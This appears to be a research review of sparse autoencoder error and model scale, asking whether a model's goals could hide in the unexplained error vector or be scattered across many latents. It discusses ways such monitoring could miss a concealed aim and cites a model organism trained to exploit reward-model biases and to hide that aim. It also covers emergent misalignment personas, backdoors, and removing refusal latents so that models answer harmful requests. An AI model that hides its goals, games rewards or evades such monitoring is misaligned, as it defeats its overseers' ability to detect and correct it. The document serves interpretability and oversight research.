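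The effect on predictions is harder to compare, since the same increase in loss is a bigger setback for a stronger model. One way to compare it is to find the size of an intact Pythia model with the same loss. With reconstructions inserted, Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 3.20 nats, slightly worse than the 3.19 of the intact Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-1.4B with reconstructions had a loss of 3.30, which by interpolation matches an intact model of about 1 billion parameters. By this measure, the SAE reduced the larger model's effective size by about 80% and the smaller one's by only about a quarter.

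Training may account for part of that gap. Every SAE was trained on the same 5 million tokens, repeated about 16 times. With 64 latents active per token, the average latent in the Pythia-6.9B dictionary was active on half as many training examples as in the Pythia-1.4B dictionary, and on an eighth as many as in the Pythia-70M dictionary.

Differences between model families can also be as large as the effect of size. Among the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the error outside PC1 ranged from 0.22 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.33 for Qwen-2.5-7B. That difference is larger than the one between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B.

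### Vectors for whole captions and images

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compare two sizes from each of 12 model families. They study why different models represent the same things in similar ways, but an appendix gives SAE errors for every model at the same widths and numbers of active latents. The SAEs take one vector per caption or image as input. For language models, this vector is the middle layer's residual stream, averaged over the caption and then scaled to length 1.

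The figures below are for dictionaries of 8,192 latents. COCO and CC3M are collections of images with captions.

| Family | Sizes | COCO, 32 active | COCO, 128 active | CC3M, 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2LLM (text embeddings) | 1.7B → 4B | 0.263 → 0.304 | 0.226 → 0.274 | 0.393 → 0.436 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B → 4B | 0.277 → 0.280 | 0.201 → 0.215 | 0.386 → 0.379 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B → 3B | 0.283 → 0.273 | 0.209 → 0.206 | 0.332 → 0.340 |
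| Qwen3 | 1.7B → 4B | 0.294 → 0.286 | 0.231 → 0.221 | 0.325 → 0.326 |
| BEiT (images) | base → large | 0.425 → 0.454 | 0.329 → 0.370 | 0.465 → 0.498 |
| ViT-MAE (images) | large → huge | 0.339 → 0.318 | 0.233 → 0.233 | 0.329 → 0.306 |

The larger versions of F2LLM and BEiT are harder to reconstruct than the smaller ones in every column. For the three general language models, the differences are small, and which size is harder to reconstruct depends on the text. The larger ViT-MAE is easier to reconstruct than the smaller one with 32 active latents, but on COCO this advantage disappears with 128.

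These numbers, which Bangachev and colleagues call residuals, are reconstruction errors for vectors of length 1, not FVUs. Vectors averaged over short captions may all lie close together, more so in some models than in others, so two models with the same residual could leave different shares of variance unexplained. Averaging also removes much of what distinguishes one token from the next. The table is therefore good evidence against the claim that larger models always reconstruct worse, but we can infer little from it about the token-by-token activations that most SAEs work on.

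### Harder to reconstruct, but with better latents

A higher error doesn't necessarily make the latents less useful. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on three DINOv3 image models of 22, 86 and 303 million parameters. These models divide an image into patches, which serve as tokens.

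The larger models had higher error at the same sparsity. The plot shows raw squared error, which also rises when activations have larger norms, so it does not on its own show that a larger share of the variance is missing. Normalised error gives a better comparison for two SAEs with similar numbers of active latents (95 and 90), on the final layers of the two smaller models. It was 0.29 for the smaller of these models and 0.36 for the larger.

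To judge the latents, the researchers used images in which people had labelled regions such as "person" or "toilet". For each of 151 classes, they found the latent that best predicted which patches belonged to it. The mean average precision, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.203 for the smallest model, 0.312 for the middle one and 0.319 for the largest.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first increase in size. The share of classes with a reasonably good latent fell slightly from the middle model to the largest, from 43% to about 40%. The SAEs also differed in sparsity, because Beattie and colleagues selected the one with the best-matching latents for each model. The SAE they selected for the largest model used only 6.5 latents per patch. Its latents matched human concepts well, but it left about 70% of the variance unexplained.

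All three models learned from the same larger model, so the researchers conjecture that the three represent the same concepts. If so, the higher error in the larger models does not come from extra concepts that lack latents.

Evidence on latent quality in language models is mixed. Delisle and Tan found that the share of latents with a close counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start rose from 47% in Pythia-70M to 62% in Pythia-6.9B, but was lower in Llama-3.1-70B (56%) than in Llama-3.1-8B (66%).

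He and colleagues tested one refusal latent in each of two Qwen3 models by adding its direction to the activations to try to make the model refuse every request. On one set of harmless prompts, the refusal rate rose from 4% to 10% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 3% to 52% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The effect was much stronger in the larger model, but one latent per model is very little evidence, and the result depends on how strongly the researchers added the direction.

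### Released dictionary suites

Researchers have released large collections of SAEs that might help compare model sizes. Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 family, and Qwen-Scope covers Qwen3 base models. A suite from He et al. covers the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with SAEs for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs.

The Qwen3 suite provides only weak evidence that larger models leave more variance unexplained. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance at nearly every location. In the 4-billion-parameter model, they explained notably less of the variance in the middle layers' MLP outputs but still did well on the residual stream. For the 8-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues released residual-stream SAEs for only the first nine layers and did not evaluate them.

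Comparing one suite with another is riskier because massive activations affect their scores differently. Delisle and Tan found that the error outside PC1 was typically 2.1 times the total FVU for Gemma Scope 2, but the two were almost equal for the original Gemma Scope. At an FVU of 0.10, the error outside PC1 would therefore be about 0.21 for a Gemma Scope 2 SAE and just over 0.10 for an original Gemma Scope SAE. Suites also differ in their training text. The Qwen-Scope team used Qwen's proprietary pretraining data, and He and colleagues used public educational web pages.

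### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would compare subject models from one family that differ only in size, with the same architecture, training text and tokenizer. It would also cover several layers, matched by relative depth. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, SAEs preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in layers 2 to 4 (counting from 0), and gradually better after that. If a test compared the models at only one early layer, this pattern could look like an effect of size.

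Width and sparsity are harder to settle, because as the number of dimensions grows, researchers can't hold fixed both the number of latents and its ratio to the number of dimensions. The same is true of active latents. Researchers would therefore need to train a grid of SAEs on each model and compare whole curves. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents would measure how much a person can learn by reading a fixed number of them. Comparing SAEs with the same ratio of active latents to dimensions would test whether the larger model is harder to describe even when the description can grow with it.

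Researchers should train each SAE until its error stops improving, since equal amounts of data put wider dictionaries at a disadvantage. They should report error outside the directions that massive activations dominate, and convert loss increases into equivalent training compute. Comparing the SAEs with principal components that use the same number of coefficients would show whether any increase in error is specific to SAEs. Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts, as Engels and colleagues did, would help show whether wider dictionaries could remove the increase.

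Gao and colleagues came closest to this design. They varied the width, used the same relative depth in each model and normalised the activations. But they made the comparison at only one number of active latents. Outside researchers also cannot repeat it, because OpenAI has not released the models.

### How far the evidence reaches

The public comparisons stop well short of the largest models. Delisle and Tan's reconstruction results end at 9 billion parameters, since they used Llama-3.1-70B only to study the latents. Bangachev and colleagues stopped at 4 billion, and they note that frontier language models now have more than a trillion. A trillion parameters is about 110 times 9 billion, a slightly larger increase than the one from Pythia-70M to Pythia-6.9B, over which the error outside PC1 rose from 0.11 to 0.28. If that trend continued, SAEs with 64 active latents would leave a large part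 of a frontier model's activations unexplained, but if frontier models behave like Gemma 2, size might make little difference.

The SAE errors published for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 cannot show how error changes with model size, because the models have different architectures and their SAEs differ in width and sparsity. Anyone who wants to rely on a dictionary for a frontier model would have to measure its error on that model, and for most such models only the developer can do this.

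## Could a model's goals sit in the unexplained part?

Measuring an SAE's error on a frontier model would show how much the SAE leaves out, but not whether the missing part includes goal-relevant computation. An aim could escape notice in the error vector only if all of the following are true:

1. The error vector has room for the variables that carry the aim.
2. SAE training tends to leave those variables out.
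3. Later layers of the subject model act on them.
4. The aim leaves no recognisable trace in the latents, at the same layer or any other.

There is good evidence that models use the error vector and that it has room for a lot of information, but much less evidence that goals in particular are stored there, or that they would leave no trace elsewhere.

### How little variance a decision needs

The activations of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the average direction holds about 0.024% of the variance. An error vector that holds 10% of the variance holds as much as about 410 average directions. In principle, each of these directions could carry a separate decision, such as whether to comply with a request.

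Later layers could read such a variable reliably. Suppose a variable with two equally common values accounts for 80% of the variance along its direction, and bell-shaped noise from other features accounts for the rest. A simple threshold would identify the right value on about 98% of tokens. If the SAE missed this direction completely, its FVU might rise only from 0.1000 to 0.1002, which is too small an increase to notice.

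A variable could also matter while holding far less variance than this. In Llama-3.1-8B, massive activations put 96.7% of the variance along one direction, and the other directions hold an average of about 0.0008% each. Delisle and Tan's SAE had an FVU of only 0.0083, but its error held as much variance as about 1,000 of these smaller directions.

This calculation shows only that the error vector has room for information about a model's goals. It applies equally to any other variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, so it cannot show whether the vector contains anything about goals, as opposed to grammar, obscure facts or noise.

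### Rare aims and persistent ones

SAE training is more likely to leave out a goal that is rarely active. Suppose a goal affects the model's processing on only 100 tokens in every million conversations. If the average conversation has 1,000 tokens, that is one token in 10 million. If the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found for named concepts also applies to goals, a dictionary would need about 10 million live latents to have an even chance of including one for this goal. The omission would not be noticeable in the FVU, because even a complete failure to reconstruct the activations on those 100 tokens would add only about one ten-millionth to it.

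The rule may be too pessimistic for goals. A rare goal might show up as a combination of common latents, such as ones for deception and money. If researchers can guess when a goal would appear, they can also train an SAE on text about those circumstances.

An aim that is active on a large share of tokens is common enough for an SAE to learn, but a sparse code may still leave it out. Suppose the aim is a variable with two values, each present on half of all tokens, and that it accounts for the average 0.024% of the variance. A latent active on half the tokens could represent it. This would add an average of half an active latent per token, so the gain would be about 0.05% of the variance per active latent.

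For comparison, Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 implies that allowing one more active latent in a dictionary of 16.8 million lowers the FVU by about 0.19 percentage points when 32 are active, 0.075 when 64 are active and 0.03 when 128 are active. An SAE with an L0 of 32 or 64 would therefore reconstruct activations better by using its active latents for things other than the aim. At an L0 of 128, it would do better to include the aim. This comparison is rough because it applies a formula for one model to activations of another size. But it suggests that very sparse dictionaries, which are also the easiest to read, are the most likely to leave out persistent variables. Widening the dictionary may not help much, especially since Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs have high error on the same tokens.

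In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs learn latents that are active on a large share of tokens and often have no clear meaning. They changed the sparsity penalty to discourage latents that are active on more than about 10% of tokens, which removed most of them but made reconstruction slightly worse. The resulting dictionary is easier to read, but whatever the common latents represented must now be in other latents or in the error vector. Such a change could therefore hide a persistent aim.

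An aim that is represented the same way on every token would be in neither the latents nor the error vector, because the SAE's constant offset would absorb it. An aim could also be built into the weights, as a fixed tendency of later layers to respond to certain facts in particular ways. The activations would then contain the facts but no variable for the aim, so even a perfect dictionary of activations would not reveal it.

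### Decisions that pass through the error vector

Circuit researchers can measure how much a model relies on the error vectors by treating each one as an extra unit alongside the latents. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of every layer. The error vectors held 1–15% of the variance.

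They compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", using a measure $m$ of how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The indirect effect of a unit $a$ is

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

This is the change in $m$ when the model runs on the first input but the unit takes the value it has on the second. A large effect means the unit carries information about whether the subject is plural. The researchers used gradients to estimate the effects of all the latents and error vectors, and kept the units with the largest effects.

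Removing the residual stream's error vectors severely disrupted the model. But removing just a few latents ended the model's ability to choose the right verb, even though every error vector stayed in place. The model therefore needed both the error vectors and those latents for this task. Marks and colleagues also noticed that better SAEs tended to leave a smaller share of the total effect in error vectors.

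Another of their experiments is more relevant to the question of goals, because it concerns a decision rule that nobody intended. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time. They then examined the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. After that, its answers matched gender 54% of the time, close to chance, and profession 88.5% of the time.

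If the gender rule had depended mainly on the error vectors, removing latents would not have eliminated it. This result is encouraging, but gender is a very common property of text, and Pythia-70M is a tiny model. A rare or persistent goal could still depend mainly on the error vectors.

Error vectors may be necessary because the model uses them to compute later latents. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post about an AI Safety Camp project, tests this on Gemma 2 2B with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers replaced the residual stream's error vectors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. This left only 13% of the model's preference for the right verb, measured against a baseline with every unit at its average. Returning about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values then restored roughly 80% of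 the preference.

In this case, much of what passed through the error vectors reappeared as latents a few layers later. Someone reading latents at several layers could therefore see a result that was partly missing at an earlier layer. But restoring a latent for "plural subject" nearly gives the model the answer, so the experiment does not rule out other routes through the error vectors.

It is also unclear whether the error vectors carried information about the sentence or only kept the activations within the range that later layers can handle. A commenter on the post suggested testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. One of the researchers replied that swapping in error vectors from a sentence with a different subject pushed the model towards the other verb form, which suggests that the error vectors do carry information about the particular sentence.

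### The share of influence that starts in errors

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the influence on an output comes from errors. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts what the MLPs write to the residual stream. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The error is the part of the MLP output that the transcoder fails to predict, so the estimates do not apply directly to SAEs on the residual stream.

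For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph in which latents, errors and the words of the prompt influence one another and the output. An error has no inputs in this graph, so anyone tracing an influence backwards has to stop there. They report two scores:

- Completeness is the share of the direct input to important units that comes from latents or the prompt, and not from errors.
- The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that someone can trace all the way back to the prompt.

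The table gives the scores for one example prompt and a small 18-layer model. Per-layer transcoders are a simpler design in which each latent contributes to only one layer.

| Design | Completeness | Replacement score | Influence starting in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The two designs are almost equally complete at each step, but errors accumulate along a path. On another prompt, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If 80% of the influence survives each of 2.3 steps, about 60% survives in total, and if 78% survives each of 3.7 steps, about 40% does. These totals are close to the measured scores. A dictionary that explains most of each step can therefore leave much of a long chain of reasoning untraceable.

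The calculation behind these percentages ignores the sign of each influence, so an error that promotes an answer and one that suppresses it both add to the total, even though their effects may cancel. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of a decision would change if the errors disappeared.

In one case, errors hid almost everything about what caused a safety-relevant decision. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software in garbled spelling. The model refused, and latents related to refusal were active just before its answer. But almost all the units on the garbled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those latents. For someone monitoring the model, seeing the decision without its cause is much better than seeing neither, but it would not show which features of a request lead the model to refuse.

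Such failures are most likely on unusual text, because researchers train transcoders on ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the same method on more typical prompts and found mechanisms for planning and refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The graphs also leave out why each attention head attends to particular earlier words. They treat this as given and don't mark the omission as an error. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the right option but not how it identified that option as right. If a goal worked by directing the model's attention, it could be missing from the graph even if the transcoder had no error.

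### Comparing latents with raw activations

Another way to look for missing information is to train linear probes on different versions of the same activations. Smith and colleagues did this to detect harmful intent in users' requests to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with added jailbreaks, and tested them on prompts from other sources with jailbreaks not in the training set. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters.

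They measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A probe on the raw activations reached 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower, so it misranked about 1 pair in 20 instead of about 1 in 1,000. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data narrowed the gap to 0.039. Probes on a single latent did worse, and probes on several latents came closer to the raw probe but still generalised less well.

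The gap between raw activations and reconstructions bears most directly on the error vector. Apart from a constant, a linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Because the activation is the reconstruction plus the error vector $e$, its score has two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

A probe on reconstructions cannot use the second part, so if it does worse than the raw probe on the same prompts, the error vector may contain useful information about intent. But on new prompts of the same kind as the training data, it did only 0.002 worse, so the reconstructions contained nearly everything needed to classify those. On the unfamiliar prompts, the SAE may have left out important information, or training on reconstructions may have produced a probe that relies on clues that generalize less well. Researchers could find out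 which by training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts, or by calculating the two parts of the raw probe's score separately.

The weaker results from single latents are even less informative about the error vector. Even if the reconstruction is perfect, a latent can miss cases because of absorption or because harmful intent combines several concepts. Smith and colleagues list several such explanations and suspect that more than one applies.

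*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent in Gemma 2 9B that detected mentions of living rooms almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on the same scale as AUROC. On French translations, its score fell to 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase. The missing information could be in a separate latent for French, in which case the problem is feature splitting, not the error vector.

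Across 113 classification tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding probes based on SAE latents to a set of five standard methods, even when training examples were scarce or unbalanced. They caution that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a small advantage. The results are evidence against using current SAEs as detectors, but they do not show that concepts are missing from the reconstructions.

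Probes are also limited evidence about a model's goals. A probe can find information that the model never uses. And a user's harmful intent is a fact about the prompt, which the model may represent regardless of its own goals.

The raw probe's success is still reassuring in one respect, because it shows that information outside the latents can be readable, since a probe can use the whole activation, including the error vector. But training a probe requires labelled examples. People can label harmful requests, but not examples of an aim they do not know about. Unsupervised methods such as SAEs are therefore attractive for finding unknown aims, which are also the aims for which their omissions matter most.

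### Whether the size of the error gives a warning

A dictionary's FVU is a poor guide to whether its latents contain the directions that matter for safety. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), researchers used 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. Neither FVU nor L0 reliably predicted which SAEs best balanced safety and usefulness. The researchers suspect that having latents for the relevant directions matters more, though they still expect a very poor reconstruction to do harm.

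Work on image models suggests that a very high error can be a useful warning. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses latents to steer CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When an SAE was given unfamiliar kinds of images and its FVU was high, more of the steering direction lay in the error vector, and steering became less reliable. The researchers turned steering off when the error was too large, which brought performance back towards that of the unmodified model.

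The two results are compatible because the first compares several reasonably good SAEs on the same data, while the second tests an SAE on data that it reconstructs badly. A monitor could use the second result by flagging any text on which the error is unusually large, such as the garbled request to Claude. But this would not catch a decision that accounts for 0.02% of the variance on ordinary text.

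### An aim that researchers planted

The most encouraging evidence comes from models in which researchers have planted an aim and then tried to detect it. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers had four teams investigate such a model. Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

The planted aim was to give answers that would score highly with reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained Llama on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring answers that recommend films or urge people to vote. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases. The model also learned to exploit five biases that the researchers had left out of this second stage, which suggests that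 it had acquired a general aim rather than just a set of habits. After the researchers also trained the model not to reveal this aim, questioning it almost never uncovered the aim.

They then looked for the aim with an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on the original Llama model. They summed each latent's activation at the start of the model's answers across many prompts and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of these was active where the model exploited a bias, such as when it recommended a film, encouraged people to vote or gave a country's population in brackets. It was also active on the invented documents, which suggests that the model had linked these behaviours to the information about reward models in its training text.

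This result counts against the idea that an aim would be confined to the error vector. The SAE had never been trained on the altered model or the invented documents, so it had no latent made for this aim, but the aim still affected an existing latent. In the original exercise, the researchers had trained the SAE on the planted documents, which made it much more likely that some latents would match the aim.

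Even so, a person might not have recognised the aim from this latent, because in the original model it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and also to text about machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped an auditing team. The latent's activity also shows only that it accompanies the behaviour, not that it causes it.

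Planted aims are probably easier to find than aims that arise on their own. Thousands of ordinary prompts trigger this planted aim, and the training documents describe it explicitly. Under the frequency rule, both facts make it more likely to show up in the latents. The same concern applies to the audits with natural language autoencoders, which also used a deliberately misaligned model.

### The missing experiment

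A direct test would take a model with a known goal, remove either the error vectors or the latents, and measure whether the model still pursues the goal. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The closest is the experiment on verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, but choosing between "go" and "goes" is very different from pursuing a goal.

Other experiments that remove the error vector, such as those by Engels and colleagues and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, measure its effect on the model's average loss. If the error vector held a goal that rarely affects the model's output, removing the vector might barely change this average. For example, a change of 10 nats on one token in 10 million would change the average by only a millionth of a nat.

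The result of a direct test would also need careful interpretation, because removing error vectors at many layers damages a model's abilities in general, as the grammar experiments show. If the model stopped pursuing its aim, it might have lost the variable that carried the aim, or it might be too impaired to act on it.

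## Could a model's goals be scattered across many latents?

Even if no part of a goal were left in the error vector, the goal could still go unnoticed if splitting and absorption divided it among too many latents. This scattering would interfere with detection, which involves monitoring a latent to find out when a concept is present, and with attribution, which involves tracing a behaviour back to the latents that caused it.

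### How scattering would defeat inspection

Suppose 20 specific latents have each absorbed 2% of the occurrences of "deceiving the user". The general latent is then active on only 60% of them. Absorption removes the same kinds of case every time, so if one of the 20 latents covers lies about test results, a model that lies only about those could do so hundreds of times without activating the general latent. If the general latent instead missed 40% of occurrences at random, a monitor would still catch most models that deceive repeatedly, since the chance of missing five deceptive answers in a row would be about 1%. Monitoring all 21 latents would solve the problem, but someone would first have to find the other 20 in a dictionary that may have millions.

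Suppose 50 latents each contribute 2% of the effect that produces a behaviour. Attribution would show no single important latent, and the ten strongest would account for only 20% of the effect. If the behaviour appears in half of the model's answers and the effects add up, removing one latent lowers the rate from 50% to 49%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 40,000 answers with the latent and another 40,000 without it. Removing all 50 would end the behaviour, which a few dozen answers would show, so the hard part is knowing which latents to test together.

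### Misaligned personas

The best evidence that something like a goal can be concentrated in a few latents comes from emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code or give bad car advice can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in GPT-4o with an SAE of 2.1 million latents. Using 44 prompts that tend to elicit misbehaviour, they found the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each latent and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

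The strongest is a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o towards it made 57% of answers misaligned, about as many as fine-tuning on bad advice did. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The change in activation of this single latent, out of 2.1 million, also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

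But no single latent reproduced everything the fine-tuned models did:

| Version of GPT-4o | Misaligned overall | Power-seeking | Illegal recommendations | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered with "toxic persona" | 57% | 68% | 54% | 0% |
| Steered with "sarcastic advice" | 43% | 63% | 76% | 0% |
| Steered with "sarcasm/satire" | 38% | 78% | 43% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice (eight models) | 56–71% | 59–79% | 83–96% | 61–92% |
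| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 20% | 33% | 14% | 12% |

The factual errors may be missing because the fine-tuning data taught the models to give wrong answers directly, which requires no persona. The mixture of latents also depended on the data. Obviously bad advice mainly activated sarcasm latents, while subtly bad advice activated an understatement latent.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They read descriptions of the latents that had changed most and picked about 30 promising ones per model. Of these, 20% caused misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Latents chosen at random from those that had changed most almost never caused misalignment.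 Most latents in this pool had no visible connection to alignment, and the size of a latent's change did not predict how well it steered. Without the earlier work on personas, the researchers would have had much less idea which descriptions to pick.

Steering can also make a behaviour look more concentrated than it is. Adding a direction at high strength shows that later layers respond to it, but not how much it contributed to the misaligned model's own behaviour. Subtracting the direction is a better test, but Wang and colleagues' ten latents point in more similar directions than random latents do, so subtracting one also removes part of what the others contribute. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the latents that caused the most misalignment when added did not reliably remove it when subtracted from the fine-tuned models.

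A follow-up post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning. The latent with the largest fall is most active on the marker that begins each of the assistant's answers. Steering towards it brought misalignment below 1% in every model without making the answers incoherent. Even here, the single strong latent was accompanied by many weaker ones. The other nine of the ten latents that best restored alignment ranked between 66th and 950th by the size of their fall, and the search may have missed others because it stopped at 1,000.

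Work on neurons also suggests that fine-tuning builds on what a model already has. In their second November 2026 post, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their test models have backdoors (bad behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger), emergent misalignment, or traits picked up from seemingly unrelated data. Fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining, and examining the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. This is encouraging because labels for the original neurons should remain useful after fine-tuning.

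Shone and Dunlap also used neurons as detectors, choosing them by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone still has to know what to look for to choose neurons this way.

### Refusal

Refusal looks far more scattered. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (September 2025) searched for latents whose removal makes chat models answer harmful requests. They computed a refusal direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and took the latents closest to it in each layer. They then discarded blocks of five latents whose removal hardly changed the probability that the answer would begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry".

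This left 110 latents in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B. With these latents removed, Llama gave harmful answers to 70% of 861 harmful prompts, and Gemma to 33%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active latents had almost no effect. The latent counts combine many prompts and several layers, so they overstate how many latents are involved in any one refusal.

Prakash and colleagues note that removing a single direction from the activations across layers also stops several models from refusing. Refusal can therefore be concentrated in one direction of activation space and still be scattered across a dictionary. The scattering comes at least partly from the SAE, which is consistent with the view that the training objective causes splitting. So someone who already knows the concept can often avoid the scattering by working with a direction instead of latents.

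Most of the refusal latents would have been hard to recognise from their descriptions. Some descriptions mentioned harm or violence, but most were about programming constructs or punctuation. The researchers also sorted Llama's latents by the type of harmful prompt that activated them, such as privacy violations. When three people assigned types using the descriptions and the text that most activated each latent, their majority labels matched this sorting only 13% of the time.

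The search also uncovered redundancy. In Llama, 77 of the 110 latents were inactive on the prompts where they were supposed to matter, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. Removing only the active latents produced fewer harmful answers than removing the full set, 372 instead of about 600 in Llama and 103 instead of about 280 in Gemma, even though removing an inactive latent should have no effect. Prakash and colleagues infer that removing the active latents causes inactive ones to become active and restore the refusal. If so, examining only the latents active in the intact model would miss these backups.

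The role of the backups is less clear. In Llama, about 70% of them activated on the token that marks the start of the text. A transformer's first token receives no information from later tokens, so a latent's activity there cannot depend on whether the request is harmful. Such a latent might still make the model more likely to refuse in general. For example, when the researchers strengthened such latents in Gemma, the model refused to discuss the benefits of meditation.

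### Reassembling a latent family

If a concept is scattered across many latents, researchers could try to recover it by grouping latents that point in similar directions, activate together, or have similar effects on the output.

Direction is the easiest to use because it requires only the dictionary. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) applies it to steering. Existing methods compare examples with and without a property, score each latent by how much its activity differs, and steer with the highest-scoring ones. Liu and colleagues noticed that some low-scoring latents pointed in nearly the same direction as a linear probe for the property, and they attribute this to feature splitting. Their method fills some of the places in the steering set with close neighbours of the top latents, and scales each neighbour's contribution by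 its similarity.

This raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, which covered two models, three tasks and four scoring methods. The average gain was about 1.4 percentage points and the largest was 4.5. Scattering among neighbours therefore makes steering measurably but only slightly less effective, at least towards familiar properties such as positive sentiment.

The method needs examples of the property to start from. Clustering an entire dictionary by direction avoids this requirement, but someone would still have to recognise which cluster mattered. A search for close neighbours can also miss absorption, because an absorbing latent, such as the one for "short", may point only slightly towards the concept it has absorbed.

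Grouping latents that are active on the same tokens would tend to leave related latents in separate groups. Absorption makes the general latent inactive when the specific one is active, and latents for Siamese and Persian cats rarely share a token. Counting co-activation over whole passages might work better, but it would also group latents that merely share a topic.

Prakash and colleagues tried something more flexible, a factorization machine, which predicts whether a prompt is harmful from latents and pairs of latents:

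$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $w_i$ is its separate effect, and $v_i$ is a list of 20 learned numbers that determines how it combines with other latents. Latents with similar lists play similar roles in the prediction, even if their directions differ. The researchers collected latents whose lists resembled those of the refusal latents they already had.

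In Llama, removing only the newly found latents produced harmful answers to 330 of the 372 prompts tested, so the method had found another group of latents that refusal depends on. In Gemma, the same test produced harmful answers to only 8 prompts, about 3% of those tested. The method needs prompts that someone has labelled as harmful or harmless, so it would not find a goal that no one has labelled.

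Downstream effect seems the most natural basis for grouping latents that serve a goal, because they should push the output the same way even when their subjects differ. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank individual latents by effect, which could be a first step towards such groups. They take prompts to which a model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and estimate how much each latent favoured each response:

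$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation on a prompt token, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation, $d_i$ is the latent's direction, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the response. The score is high when the direction is stronger than average in the activation and makes the response more likely. They average the scores over tokens and prompts, and subtract the score for the good response from the score for the bad one.

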